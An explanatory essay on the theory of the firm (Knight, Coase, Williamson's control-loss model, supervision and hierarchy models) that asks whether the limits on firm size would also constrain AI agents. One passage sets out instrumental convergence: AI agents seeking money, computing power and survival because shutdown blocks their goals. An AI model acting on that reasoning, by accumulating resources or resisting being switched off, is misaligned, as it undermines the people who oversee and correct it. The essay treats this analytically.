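# Why firms do not grow without bound, and whether the same limits would hold for an AI agent

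## What it means for firm size to be limited

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics concerned with why businesses exist, what they do themselves instead of buying from others, and how large they become. One of its oldest problems is why firms stop growing. Some firms are enormous, but none comes close to carrying out all of the world's production, and economists have disagreed since the 1930s about what prevents this. Their explanations include the cost of organising work, the distortion of orders in a long chain of command, the scarcity of good managers, and the time it takes to train new ones.

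The American economist Frank Knight stated the puzzle in 1933, in a preface to a reissue of his book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. A firm without competitors can charge well above its costs. Two rivals can therefore gain by merging, the merged firm can gain by absorbing a third, and the same reasoning applies to every further merger. Knight called this "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion of the firm", and concluded that an equally powerful force must make firms less efficient at earning money as they grow, since otherwise competition could not exist. *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), by the British economist Ronald Coase, quoted the remark and added that the puzzle remains even without monopoly. If directing people inside a firm saves the expense of bargaining with them on a market, it is not clear why anyone still uses markets.

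Knight could infer from the existence of competition that something offsets firms' incentive to expand, but he was a little quick to assume that this must be lost efficiency. Firms might also stay finite because they can only grow slowly, because most go out of business before they get very large, or because governments stop them.

### What a firm is and how large the largest are

A firm is an organisation that directs people and assets by authority instead of buying each service at a market price. The definition follows Coase, whose example was a workman who moves to another department because he is ordered to, not because wages are higher there. An employee agrees, in return for pay, to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer settles the details later. A plumber who quotes a price for each job has made no such agreement. On this view, a firm grows whenever it starts to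 organise for itself something that it or someone else used to arrange through a market.

Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006), in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, describe three other definitions of a firm's boundary. The ownership definition counts all activities whose risks fall on the same owners as one firm. Another treats the firm as a network, so that McDonald's includes the thousands of franchisees who run its restaurants under contract. The widest covers a firm's whole sphere of influence, including suppliers and distributors. The choice of definition can make a large difference to a firm's measured size. Toyota directly employed 215,000 people in 2000, but its sphere of influence probably covered more than a million. Published statistics mostly follow the legal company, which usually matches both the authority and ownership definitions.

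Amazon is the largest firm by annual sales, with $716.9 billion in 2025, compared with $713.2 billion for Walmart and $555.4 billion for the Chinese electricity company State Grid (Fortune, *Global 500*, 2026). Walmart still has more employees than Amazon. Walmart (2026) reports about 2.1 million workers and Amazon more than 1.5 million. Neither leads by market value, the total price of a company's shares. *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (Mawson, 2026) gives market values of $5 trillion for Apple and $3.98 trillion for the chipmaker Nvidia in late November 2026.

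None of these measures is very good. Market value depends on what investors expect, so it can change greatly while the organisation stays the same. Nvidia was worth $4.93 trillion at the end of October (The Straits Times, *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company*, 2026). Three weeks later, after its chief executive had resigned, it was worth roughly $3 trillion. It gained almost $1 trillion in one day when the board reinstated him (Hong, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, 2026).

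Sales are misleading in a different way, because they include the value of whatever the firm bought and passed on. Canbäck and colleagues point out that the four largest companies by revenue in 1994 were Japanese trading houses, which made almost nothing themselves and employed between 7,000 and 80,000 people each. On the current Fortune list, the drug wholesaler McKesson ranks slightly above Alphabet, Google's parent company. Value added, which is sales minus the goods and services a firm buys, avoids this problem, but firms seldom publish it. Most academic studies therefore count employees, which also suits the subject because many of the suspected costs of size come from coordinating people.

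Even the largest firms are small next to the world economy. The companies in the Fortune Global 500 had combined sales of $43.1 trillion, more than a third of world GDP, and employed 70.2 million people, or about 140,000 each on average. Amazon's sales were under 2% of that total and well under 1% of world GDP. The comparison with GDP overstates Amazon's share of the world economy, because sales include the value of inputs bought from other firms, while GDP counts only value added.

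### Economies and diseconomies of scale

A firm has economies of scale when its cost per unit, or average cost, falls as output rises, and diseconomies of scale when that cost rises as the organisation gets larger. Economists show both on one graph of average cost against output. In the textbook version, the curve is U-shaped.

Suppose a chair factory pays $900 a day for its building and machines, however many chairs it makes, and $10 per chair for wood and labour. Making more chairs also crowds the factory. Workers queue for machines and stock gets in the way, so each extra chair made in a day adds one cent to the cost of every chair made that day.

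| Chairs per day | Building and machines, per chair | Wood and labour, per chair | Crowding, per chair | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9 | $10 | $1 | $20 |
| 300 | $3 | $10 | $3 | $16 |
| 900 | $1 | $10 | $9 | $20 |

Average cost is lowest at 300 chairs a day. If customers want 3,000 chairs a day, ten factories of that size can supply them at a cost of $16 per chair, compared with $40.30 for one giant factory. Without the crowding, the cost per chair would be $13 at the ten smaller factories and $10.30 at the giant factory, which could then undercut them. Economists who want to explain why many firms survive therefore look for something that eventually makes average cost rise with size.

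Actual cost curves seem to have a wide, flat bottom rather than a sharp U shape. Canbäck and colleagues, drawing on work from the 1940s onwards, describe costs that fall at first, stay roughly level over a large range of output, and rise only at very high output, if at all. The flat range explains why large and small firms coexist in the same industry, and why existing firms mostly expand to meet growing demand. A sharp U would imply one best size, so a growing economy would instead contain more and more firms of that size.

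The same article treats the upturn at the far end as demonstrated because large firms have not expanded indefinitely. This is Knight's inference, and it has the same gap. The article's figures on American manufacturing are suggestive at best. Large manufacturers' share of value added held steady from about 1965 to the end of the 1980s, and their workforce fell from 16 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1994 while total private employment grew. But the sector was growing, so a steady share means that these firms grew in absolute terms. The series also stop in the 1990s and leave out retailing and software, which include several of today's largest firms.

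### The plant and the firm

The owner of the crowded chair factory who wants 900 chairs a day can build three factories that make 300 each, and pay $16 per chair instead of $20. Technical limits of this kind, such as the heat a furnace can stand or the number of people who fit around a production line, restrict the size of a plant (a single production site) but not the size of a firm, which can own any number of plants. Walmart, for example, became very large by opening many stores of moderate size. It runs more than 10,900 stores, with an average of fewer than 200 employees per store even when its warehouse and office staff are included.

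Knight also thought that the relation between size and efficiency followed general principles in a plant but was mostly a matter of historical accident in a firm.

If a firm's average cost rises with size, the cause must be something the owner cannot duplicate along with the factory. The obvious candidate is the management of the whole firm. Suppose a head office overseeing one chair factory costs $300 a day, which adds $1 to the cost of each chair and brings it to $17. If overseeing three factories costs $900, a chair still costs $17 and the firm can go on expanding. The average rises only if the head office costs more than three times as much. At $1,800, for example, a chair costs $18. So a theory of limited firm size has to show that management costs grow faster than the firm. The economist Herbert Simon, whom Canbäck and colleagues quote, considered the central problem of organisation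 to be "how to organize to make decisions", not efficient production.

### Four kinds of limit

People who say that firms cannot grow without bound may mean any of four things, and a list of the world's largest companies is consistent with all four.

A limit on firm size is a point beyond which growth makes a firm worse off. A firm that reached it would stay there, however much time and money it had, unless technology or management improved. Diseconomies of scale create such a limit.

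A limit on a firm's growth rate restricts how fast it can expand but does not cap its eventual size. Mawson reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in the third quarter of its 2026–27 financial year, up 103% from a year earlier. If it kept growing at that pace, its annual revenue would pass the current combined revenue of the 500 companies on Fortune's list in less than seven years. Nobody expects that, so its growth will have to slow. But a slowdown alone would not show whether the firm was near its maximum workable size or had hired faster than it could absorb new people.

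Firms can stay small because they don't last long enough to grow large, even if nothing limits their size or growth. If every firm grew by 10% a year and 5% of firms disappeared each year, a firm that lasted a century would end up almost 14,000 times its original size, but only about 6 in every 1,000 would last that long. An observer would see many small firms and a few giants, and might wrongly conclude that something was stopping the small ones from growing.

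The remaining limits come from outside the firm. The most familiar is demand, since customers will buy only so many chairs at a profitable price. Coase objected that this limits a product and not a firm, because a chairmaker who has filled the market for chairs can start making tables. Rivals stop a firm only where they can serve customers as cheaply as it can, and even then it could try to buy them, so this limit tends to depend on either costs or the law. Scarce inputs are harder to overcome. A firm that needs ever more of some metal or some type of engineer drives up the price it pays, and Coase mentions the argument that capable people would rather run a small business of their own than a department of a large one. Antitrust law counters the incentive that worried Knight by letting governments block mergers and break up monopolies. Other laws restrict firms for unrelated reasons. For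 example, Nvidia leaves sales of data-centre processors in China out of its revenue forecast because of American export restrictions. The law can also make firms larger, as in Coase's example of a sales tax that applies to a purchase from a supplier but not to the same work done in-house.

A similar puzzle has arisen in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources and survival. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal, would benefit from more money and computing power whether it wanted to cure a disease or win at chess, and being switched off would prevent it from doing either. Like Knight's monopoly gain, the thesis gives a reason to acquire more and no point at which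 to stop. Firms are in roughly the same position. They sell products as different as groceries, electricity and microchips, and nearly all of them want more capital and more customers, yet they have stayed small relative to the economy. How reassuring this is about AI depends on which limits have kept firms small, because an AI agent might not share those that come from human managers' limited attention and the time it takes to train them.

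## Coase on where the firm stops and the market begins

Coase explained both why firms exist and why they stop growing by comparing the cost of bargaining on a market with the cost of directing people inside a firm. He thought that direction becomes more expensive as a firm takes on more work, and that the firm stops growing when directing additional work would cost as much as bargaining for it on the market.

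### What a firm saves

A furniture maker without employees would have to find out what carpenters, upholsterers and drivers charge, bargain with them, and agree on a separate contract for every job. Economists now call the costs of finding prices, bargaining, and writing and enforcing contracts "transaction costs". Specialists who sell price information can reduce these costs, as can the standard procedures of a commodity exchange, but neither eliminates them. In a firm, each worker makes one contract with the employer instead of a series of contracts with fellow workers.

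A firm is especially useful when buyers do not know in advance what they will need. Suppose the furniture maker wants a carpenter for a year but does not know which pieces customers will order. The carpenter may not mind whether she makes tables or beds, so an employment contract can leave that open. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of timber can specify the main points beforehand and leave only minor details for later.

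Coase rejected other explanations for why firms exist. If the reason were that people liked taking orders, employees would accept lower pay to work under someone, but most people seem to value being their own master. If it were that people liked giving orders, managers would pay to manage instead of being paid. Knight had argued that firms arise from uncertainty, because confident people guarantee others a wage in return for directing their work. Coase replied that people with good judgement can sell it as advice, and that customers routinely promise contractors a fixed sum without directing their work. He agreed that firms would probably not exist without uncertainty, but thought it mattered because it makes detailed contracts hard to write.

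### Where the firm stops

Coase gave three reasons why a firm cannot keep saving money by replacing market exchanges with its own organisation. Each additional transaction may cost more to organise than the one before. The person in charge may make more mistakes and put labour and equipment to less valuable uses. The firm may also have to pay more for its inputs, including capable managers. He found it difficult to say whether higher input prices or weaker management mattered more.

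A firm grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. Size here means the number of transactions a firm organises, not its number of employees or its sales. Business people find the stopping point by experiment, taking on some activities and dropping others.

Suppose that a transaction costs $10 on the market and that the nth transaction costs a firm 2 + 0.1n dollars to organise. The first costs the firm $2.10. The eightieth costs $10, the same as on the market, and the firm stops there because the next would cost $10.10. Organising all 80 costs $484, compared with $800 on the market, so the firm saves $316. If it went on to 100 transactions, it would still save $295, and its savings would fall to zero only at 159. A firm can therefore grow well past its best size and still be cheaper than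 having no firm, so its survival is weak evidence that it is the right size.

The firm may stop growing sooner if it has a rival. If there are only 100 transactions to organise and two firms have identical costs, they do best with 50 each, because taking over one more would cost either firm $7.10 and save the other only $7. Coase noticed that this seems paradoxical, because a deal between the two firms costs $10 although either could organise it for less. But one firm can avoid market dealings with the other only by taking over all of its work. The other firm's 50 transactions cost $227.50 to organise separately and would cost $477.50 if added to the buyer's own 50, so the buyer would spend an extra $250 to avoid a $10 deal. The calculation assumes that the buyer could not leave the other firm's work running as before, and that assumption is far from obvious.

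The firm in this example stops growing only because the 0.1n term eventually raises the cost of organising another transaction to the market's $10. If each transaction cost $2 to organise however many there were, the firm would never stop growing. The same would be true if the cost kept rising but never passed $9, because it would always be below the market's $10. Coase wrote that a firm must naturally reach the point where the two costs are equal, but he did not prove this, and he offered no measurements of either cost.

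### Distance, variety and the telephone

Coase thought that organising costs more and mistakes become more likely when a firm's transactions are far apart, when they differ in kind, and when prices are likely to change. A growing firm tends to use up the similar work nearby, so it has to take on work that is farther away or different. Coase imagined a town surrounded by rings of industry, each making a different product. A firm that starts in one ring takes on more of the same work farther around it, until unfamiliar work in the next ring costs less to organise than familiar work far away. This also explains why firms make several products.

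Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger, since they reduced the cost of directing people at a distance. But he added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using the market. A telephone, for example, helps a buyer find suppliers and compare their prices. If it lowers market costs more than organising costs, firms will shrink.

The earlier example shows how much this matters:

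| Change | Inside cost of the nth transaction | Market cost | Firm stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 0.1n | 10 | 80 |
| Only the market cost halves | 2 + 0.1n | 5 | 30 |
| Only the inside cost halves | 1 + 0.05n | 10 | 180 |
| Both halve | 1 + 0.05n | 5 | 80 |
| Inside cost halves, market cost falls by 60% | 1 + 0.05n | 4 | 60 |

When both costs halve, the firm stays the same size, even though its activities cost less to organise. In the last row, it shrinks despite a large improvement in management. AI could lower both costs, so its effect on firm size is also uncertain.

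The effect also depends on which part of the inside cost falls. If every transaction costs $1 less, so that the nth costs $(1 + 0.1n), the stopping point moves only from 80 to 90 transactions. If the cost instead rises half as fast, so that the nth costs $(2 + 0.05n), the stopping point moves to 160. A tool that makes each task a little easier to supervise may therefore affect firm size much less than one that keeps large organisations from becoming harder to run.

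### The argument over management in 1934

Economists had been arguing for some years before Coase published about why management should become less effective as firms grow. Williams (1977), in *The Emergence of the Theory of the Firm*, explains that the English economist Alfred Marshall had a theory of competition that did not fix any particular size for a firm. Arthur Pigou accepted Marshall's theory until the mid-1920s, but in 1928 he gave the firm a U-shaped average cost curve, which fixed its size at the point where average cost was lowest. This left open why the curve should turn upwards.

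The usual answer was that a firm can add workers and machines but has only one person or group in overall charge. Nicholas Kaldor, in *The Equilibrium of the Firm* (1934), argued that this limits a firm's size only while conditions are changing. Coordination means adjusting the firm's plans to new prices, techniques and demand. Once these stop changing, there is nothing left to adjust, so the ability to coordinate is no longer scarce and cannot limit the firm's size. A firm in an unchanging economy would therefore have no definite size, and the 0.1n in the numerical example would disappear.

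Austin Robinson, a Cambridge economist, thought that management limits the size of firms. Cristiano (2015), in *Theories of the Firm in England Before Coase*, traces this view to a book Robinson published in 1931. Robinson saw no upper limit to the gains from larger-scale technology, but thought management had a largest efficient size. His 1934 article on the subject was also part of what Cristiano calls a rather sterile exchange with Philip Sargant Florence, who saw no such limit. Florence argued that an organisation, not an individual, manages a large firm, and that its members can specialise just as factory workers do.

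The dispute had a practical side, because many people in Britain in the 1920s wanted to rescue struggling industries such as cotton by merging their firms, a policy known as rationalisation. Robinson and several other economists accepted that some firms were too small but denied that bigger was always better. They based their case mostly on the limits of the human mind. Frederick Lavington argued in 1927 that managers work best when they concentrate on a narrow range of processes. Arnold Plant, who had taught Coase, wrote ten years later that faster communication within a firm could not get an ever greater response from the "(still only human) organism" at its centre. If they were right, the limit comes from the people who coordinate the firm and need not apply to anything that thinks faster or can attend to more at once.

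Real economies are never static, so Kaldor and Robinson could both accept that actual firms are limited in size. But if Kaldor was right, firms should be able to grow much larger in industries with steady demand and settled technology than in volatile ones. On Robinson's view, stability would help less, because management would still become less efficient beyond some size.

Coase drew on Kaldor when he included changing prices among the things that make a firm harder to run. Change limits the size of firms only if it raises the cost of organising more than it raises the cost of using the market. Coase thought this probable but did not demonstrate it. Unpredictable needs also make long contracts hard to write and employment attractive, so more change could make firms either larger or smaller.

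### Whether the theory can be wrong

If a firm shrinks from 80 transactions to 30, an economist can say that market costs must have fallen, and if it grows to 180, that management must have improved. Unless someone can measure the two costs independently, the theory fits any outcome. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture, concedes that this was a serious problem and quotes an earlier complaint that appeals to transaction costs had a "well deserved bad name". He adds that a cost must be larger under one arrangement than under another, not just large, and must lead to predictions that could fail.

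Williamson's solution was to look at the assets a transaction requires. An asset is specific to a transaction if it loses much of its productive value when its owner uses it for something else or sells to another customer. A press that stamps the doors of one car model is highly specific, while a delivery van is much less so because many businesses can use it.

Suppose a supplier spends $1 million on such a press, which is worth only $200,000 to anyone else. Before the purchase, several suppliers can compete for the order. Afterwards, the carmaker can demand a lower price, and the supplier is better off agreeing than walking away as long as it recovers more than $200,000 of its investment. Up to $800,000 is therefore open to renegotiation. Economists call this hold-up, and the supplier can also do it to the carmaker, which cannot easily find other doors in the middle of production.

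A contract gives some protection, but nobody can foresee every change in design or demand, and problems arise when something important happens that the contract does not cover. If the carmaker owns the press, both sides answer to the same boss, who can settle the matter. Besides machines, Williamson includes locations, brand names and human skills among such assets. He points out that people can acquire specific skills while carrying out a contract that began as an ordinary purchase.

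The theory now predicts that firms will buy standard items on the market and tend to make the items that need specialised investment, especially where large disturbances are likely. It also predicts long-term contracts with safeguards for some of the cases in between. Researchers can test this by rating how specialised each component is and checking which ones a firm makes. If firms regularly made their standard parts and bought their specialised ones on simple contracts, that would count strongly against the theory.

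By 2006 there were more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics, and Williamson, who did more than anyone to develop the theory, reports that they broadly support it. This largely answers the charge that the theory cannot be tested, although a count of favourable results does not show how strongly asset specificity affects a firm's decisions. There is also some doubt about cause and effect. Williamson notes that designers can reduce a product's need for specific assets if they accept somewhat worse performance. A firm that already plans to make a part itself has less reason to do this, so the decision to make a part in-house may be partly a cause of its specialisation as well as a result.

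Even if the prediction about asset specificity always held, it would not explain why firms are limited in size. Coase saw that some transactions might always be cheaper on the market, and that this would be enough to keep markets in existence. But one firm could still organise everything else. A single company that made every specialised component in the world and bought only standard ones would fit the prediction.

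## How control is lost as a hierarchy grows

In Coase's theory, a firm stops growing only if extra work becomes steadily harder to direct, but Coase did not show why it should. Oliver Williamson offered a reason thirty years later. The head of a large firm learns about its daily work from reports that have passed through several people, and orders travel back down the same chain. If everyone along the way alters the message a little, a firm with more levels of management carries out less of what its head intended, which Williamson called control loss.

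### Messages passed along a chain

Williamson's evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who asked people to reproduce a story or drawing and gave each person's version to the next. Bartlett wanted to know how rumours, stories and designs change as they spread through a group (*Experiments on Remembering*, 1932, reissued 1995). He concluded that names and numbers seldom survived more than a few retellings and that opinions could turn into their opposites (quoted in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, 2015). The participants often believed they had passed on everything important. In one chain, eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, and the last picture was recognisably a cat.

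These experiments are rather weak evidence about firms. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, notes that later psychologists have criticised them as methodologically loose, though the basic finding has held up better. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite a 2014 article by Henry Roediger and colleagues, who concluded that virtually every experiment using Bartlett's method found more errors in longer chains. But a manager who receives a puzzling order can ask what it means, read the original memo or check the result, while Bartlett's participants had only the previous person's version. The experiments also don't measure how much of an order survives a typical level of management, and Williamson's theory depends on that number.

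### Why a growing firm adds levels

A large firm needs a long chain of command because one manager can directly supervise only a few subordinates, a number called the span of control. General Sir Ian Hamilton, quoted by Distance Consulting, recommended in 1922 that armies work towards groups of three near the top and six near the bottom. The management consultant V. A. Graicunas thought that nobody should have more than five subordinates, and that four was usually better. Actual spans are somewhat wider, between four and ten in most organisations according to *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (Goubko and Mishin, 2008).

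If each manager can supervise ten people, a firm with a hundred workers needs three levels: the workers, ten bosses and one head. It needs four if each manager can supervise only five. A firm that keeps hiring must keep adding levels, unless its managers spread their attention over more people.

### Williamson's model

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, combined the limited span of control with control loss. His model firm has n levels, with one person at the top and production workers at the bottom. Everyone above the bottom level supervises s people, so there are sⁿ⁻¹ production workers. A fraction a of the superior's intentions survives each of the n − 1 links between levels, so output is proportional to (as)ⁿ⁻¹. Each manager earns b times as much as the people directly below.

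Managers' wages do not limit the size of the firm. Suppose each manager supervises seven people (s = 7) and earns 1.5 times their pay (b = 1.5), and production workers earn $100 a day. Each level of managers then costs about 21% as much as the level below, because it has one-seventh as many people at 1.5 times the pay. All the managers together add about $27 a day per production worker, whether the firm has six levels or sixty. The total wage bill is very nearly w·sⁿ/(s − b), where w is the production wage. Goubko and Mishin report that Martin Beckmann reached a similar result in 1960 and concluded that the cost of administration could not limit the size of a firm.

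Revenue is different, because control loss reduces what every worker produces. Suppose a worker who did exactly what the owner intended would bring in $300 a day after the cost of materials, and that 90% of intentions get through each link in the hierarchy.

| Levels | Production workers | Revenue per worker | Wages per worker, including managers | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16,807 | $177 | $127 | $0.8 million |
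| 7 | 117,649 | $159 | $127 | $3.8 million |
| 8 | 823,543 | $143 | $127 | $13.4 million |
| 9 | 5,764,801 | $129 | $127 | $10.8 million |
| 10 | 40,353,607 | $116 | $127 | –$446 million |

The firm makes the most profit with eight levels. A ninth would give it seven times as many workers but cut its profit per worker from $16 to about $2, and with a tenth it would lose money on every worker.

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives a formula for the peak that treats the number of levels as continuous. If P is the revenue from a perfectly directed worker, profit is P(as)ⁿ⁻¹ – w·sⁿ/(s – b), and it is highest when

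n = 1 + [ln(w/P) + ln(s/(s – b)) + ln(ln s / ln(as))] / ln a

With the numbers above, profit peaks at 8.6 levels. If a equals 1, every order arrives intact and revenue stays at $300 per worker. The firm then earns about $173 on each worker at any size, so profit has no peak.

The peak moves a long way when a changes only a little:

| Fraction surviving each link | Levels at the peak | Best whole number of levels | Production workers |
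|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.3 | 4 | 343 |
| 0.90 | 8.6 | 8 | 823,543 |
| 0.91 | 9.6 | 9 | 5.8 million |
| 0.95 | 17.2 | 17 | 33 trillion |
| 1.00 | No peak | No limit | No limit |

If the share of control kept at each link rises from 90% to 91%, the best size for a firm becomes seven times larger. At 95%, the firm would need thousands of times more workers than there are people on Earth, so control loss would no longer be what keeps firms small. The effect is so large because halving the loss at each link roughly doubles the number of levels, and every extra level multiplies the workforce by seven. The same sensitivity would matter in a team of AI agents, where errors can also build up as one agent hands work to another.

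In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck reports that no American business had more than ten levels at the time of his doctoral research, which he finished in 2002. That would fit a value of *a* near 0.9, but firms may have had ten levels or fewer for reasons unrelated to control loss. In a statistical test on 784 large American manufacturers, Canbäck (2003) found that diseconomies of scale reduced growth and profitability. This supports the idea that large organisations have costs of their own, but he was testing a broader account of bureaucratic failure and did not measure how much control was lost at each level.

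Williamson also considered the case where a manager's control weakens as the span widens. In one version, a equals e raised to the power –ks², where k is a constant. If a is 0.90 with seven subordinates per manager, it is about 0.97 with four. A firm with a span of four would need 11 levels to direct about a million workers, but 71% of the owner's intentions would reach them, compared with 48% in the eight-level firm above. It would also make more than three times as much profit per worker, even after paying for the additional managers. So a taller hierarchy can lose less control than a flatter one of similar size. In this version, larger firms have more levels and narrower spans, although Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the formula chosen.

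A more serious weakness is that the model applies control loss to everything a worker does. A supermarket cashier can scan groceries without new orders from head office. Suppose that half of each worker's revenue came from such routine work and the other half depended on orders from the top. Revenue could then never fall below $150 per worker, which is more than the $127 in wages, and the firm could grow without limit even if a were 0.90. Williamson had become critical of his own model for a related reason by the time he returned to the limits of firms in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

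### Shirking need not add up

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain control loss instead of assuming it. In their model, employees understand their orders but would rather not work. A supervisor checks each employee some of the time and withholds pay for any idle hours he finds. Unchecked employees receive a full day's pay, so employees work more when a check is more likely. An owner who supervises everyone personally cannot expand indefinitely, because each new worker leaves less time for checking the others.

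Hiring supervisors removes this limit, even though the supervisors are just as lazy as the workers. Suppose an owner can watch ten people closely enough to make each of them work 90% of the day. If those ten become supervisors, each spends 90% of the day checking and can watch nine workers as closely as the owner watches the supervisors. The firm then has 90 workers, who also work 90% of the day. Another level brings it to 810 workers, who still work 90% of the day. In Williamson's model, the losses would compound, so three levels that each pass on 90% would leave only 73%.

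A worker's effort depends only on the worker's own pay and chance of being checked, so the loss of control does not multiply. The firm makes up for idle supervisors by giving each one slightly fewer people to watch. If every employee costs $150 a day and a worker who never shirked would bring in $300, daily profit is $1,200 with 10 workers, $9,300 with 90 and $82,200 with 810, and each further level of the hierarchy multiplies the profit again.

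All this depends on employees not knowing when a check will come. If they know, they work only while someone is watching, so an hour of supervision produces just one hour of work from one person. This holds at every level. An owner who supervises for eight hours gets eight hours of work from the supervisors, who get eight hours from the workers, so the owner gains nothing over doing the job alone. Random checks are more effective because people keep working when nobody is there, in case a check comes.

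Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the result, citing a 1981 article by Antonio Camacho and William White as a mathematical refutation. But Mookherjee sets out the proof and describes later models in which the result still holds even though nobody can observe the supervisors' effort directly. The argument seems sound given its assumptions, of which the most open to doubt is that supervisors report honestly. A worker could bribe a supervisor to keep quiet. Mookherjee cites an example by Datta in which such collusion limits firm size, because conflicting reports become less likely to expose the collusion as the firm grows. But in a model by Tsumagari, supervisors with overlapping responsibilities check one another's reports, and the firm can again grow without limit.

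McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, also find that the cost of running a hierarchy eventually stops a firm's growth. In their model the firm is inefficient, and how inefficient it is varies with the length of the hierarchy. So incentive problems can limit a firm's growth, but only under particular assumptions about what people know and how they can cheat.

Patacconi (2005) points out in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies* that economists have used "loss of control" for both lost information and shirking. Calvo and Wellisz address shirking, but not Bartlett's problem of garbled orders. Random checks can make an employee work harder, but an employee who has received a garbled order will then work harder at the wrong thing.

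### How effort changes towards the top

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the models of Williamson and of Calvo and Wellisz. The firm chooses the number of levels and the span, pay and effort at each one. If a supervisor catches an employee shirking, the employee earns nothing. A supervisor with a wider span is less likely to catch shirking, so a firm that doubles the span has to double the wage to get the same effort. As in Williamson's model, the fractions multiply down the chain, because a manager's effort affects output directly as well as by making subordinates work.

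If people can work only fully or not at all, the firm pays everyone enough to work fully, so nothing is lost between levels and the firm's size has no limit. Mookherjee concludes that if effort can instead take any value short of the maximum, revenue falls towards zero as the firm adds levels, which limits its size. He objects that Qian never explains why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its influence on subordinates. Goubko and Mishin instead read Qian's article as showing that profit keeps rising with size, and therefore that control loss cannot limit growth.

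How much control is lost depends largely on how effort changes towards the top. If every level falls 10% short of full effort, the product of the levels' efforts approaches zero as levels are added. But if workers fall 10% short, their supervisors 5%, the next level 2.5% and so on, the product stays above 81% with any number of levels. Qian found that effort increases towards the top, and that top managers work harder still as the hierarchy expands. That makes Goubko and Mishin's reading somewhat more plausible. A firm can also afford to spend a lot on getting the top levels right, because they contain few people and each affects the work of many others.

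In Goubko and Mishin's own model, too, profit peaks as the firm grows if control loss worsens towards the top of the hierarchy, but may have no peak if control loss lessens. They consider both cases possible with reasonable values. Williamson's limit therefore depends both on the average loss and on the top levels losing about as much control as the bottom ones.

### Whether control is eventually lost for good

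Williamson treated a as constant over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn asked what happens if a manager who knows too little also asks the wrong questions. They simulated one boss and one subordinate, who is honest and always obeys. The boss starts with perfect information. In each cycle she asks for more, he answers, and either message may lose a little information on the way. The quality of what she learns determines the quality of her next request. Standing reports and things he thinks she should know also give her a little information, which the published program sets at 0.3% of what she needs.

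In eight of ten simulation runs, each lasting 100 periods, control collapsed suddenly and permanently, at unpredictable times. The other two collapsed when the simulation ran for longer. The paper concludes that every organisation will eventually lose control for good, even in a completely stable environment. It argues that the same would happen in a group without bosses, because its members also depend on imperfect messages.

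In their first version, the quality of an answer was proportional to the quality of the request, and control varied without collapsing. They thought this unrealistic and raised the quality of the request to the power 1.2, so that a 90% request gets an 88% answer and a 50% request gets a 44% answer, even before any garbling. They argued that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. This is plausible and has some experimental support, but they chose the figure of 1.2 rather than measuring it.

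That choice creates a tipping point. As long as the boss has more than about 98.5% of the information she needs, the standing reports can repair small losses. Below that level, her information keeps getting worse, even if no further message loses anything, until she has less than 1% of what she needs. Since the losses are random, enough of them will eventually occur close together to push her below that level.

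The collapse also depends on the boss learning little in any other way. If the standing reports supplied 9% of what she needs instead of 0.3%, her information would recover from any level, even if every message were garbled as badly as the program allows. Accounts, inspectors and customer complaints could plausibly supply that much. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn accept that better information would postpone a collapse but maintain that nothing can prevent one, a claim their own equation does not support. They also leave out the possibility that somebody replaces the boss. Even if they were right, their result would limit how long a firm lasts, not how large it grows. They did not test whether larger firms collapse sooner, though a firm with more links between managers has more places where a collapse can start.

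Their real examples are less drastic. One author came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone in the 1980s that had no vehicles because the local government had not provided any. Work stopped after a few months, yet the foreign experts were still there two or three years later, and spending probably stayed within the budget. They also argue that BP controlled its finances well in the 2000s but its management knew too little about safety, which led to disasters at a Texas refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. In both cases an organisation lost control of one activity but kept control of another. BP survived, and its managers learned from the disasters what they had not learned from reports.

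## Why a merged firm cannot do everything its parts did

The head of a large firm could limit the harm from garbled orders by leaving most decisions to the people who already make them and sending orders only when the likely benefit justifies it. Williamson came to think that this possibility undermined every existing explanation of why firms are limited in size, including his own. In his 1985 book, he asked why a large firm cannot do whatever a collection of small firms can do, and then improve on it.

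### The argument for merging everything

Selective intervention means leaving a merged unit alone except where interference yields a net gain. If a firm can do this, there is a simple argument that it should never stop merging:

1. After a merger, each former firm can carry on exactly as before, so together they can earn what they earned apart.
2. The new head office can step in wherever this would raise total profit, and nowhere else.
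3. There is nearly always something to gain, if only from pooling cash or dropping duplicate overheads.
4. The merged firm therefore earns more than its parts did, and the same reasoning applies to the next merger.

In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a dozen public companies becoming divisions of one firm. Their chief executives stay on as division managers with the same incentives, the firm collects the same accounts for each division, and investors can buy "tracking stocks" tied to a single division. If three such companies each earn $100 million a year and the new head office costs $5 million, the merged firm makes $295 million if it changes nothing else. If it then saves $12 million by combining their shipping departments, it makes $307 million.

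Knight argued in 1921 that uncertainty limits how large a business anyone can manage. But Williamson pointed out that two firms face no more uncertainty together than apart, and perhaps less, because neither has to guess what the other will do. The merged firm can also leave local managers the decisions they make best, so nobody has to understand the whole business.

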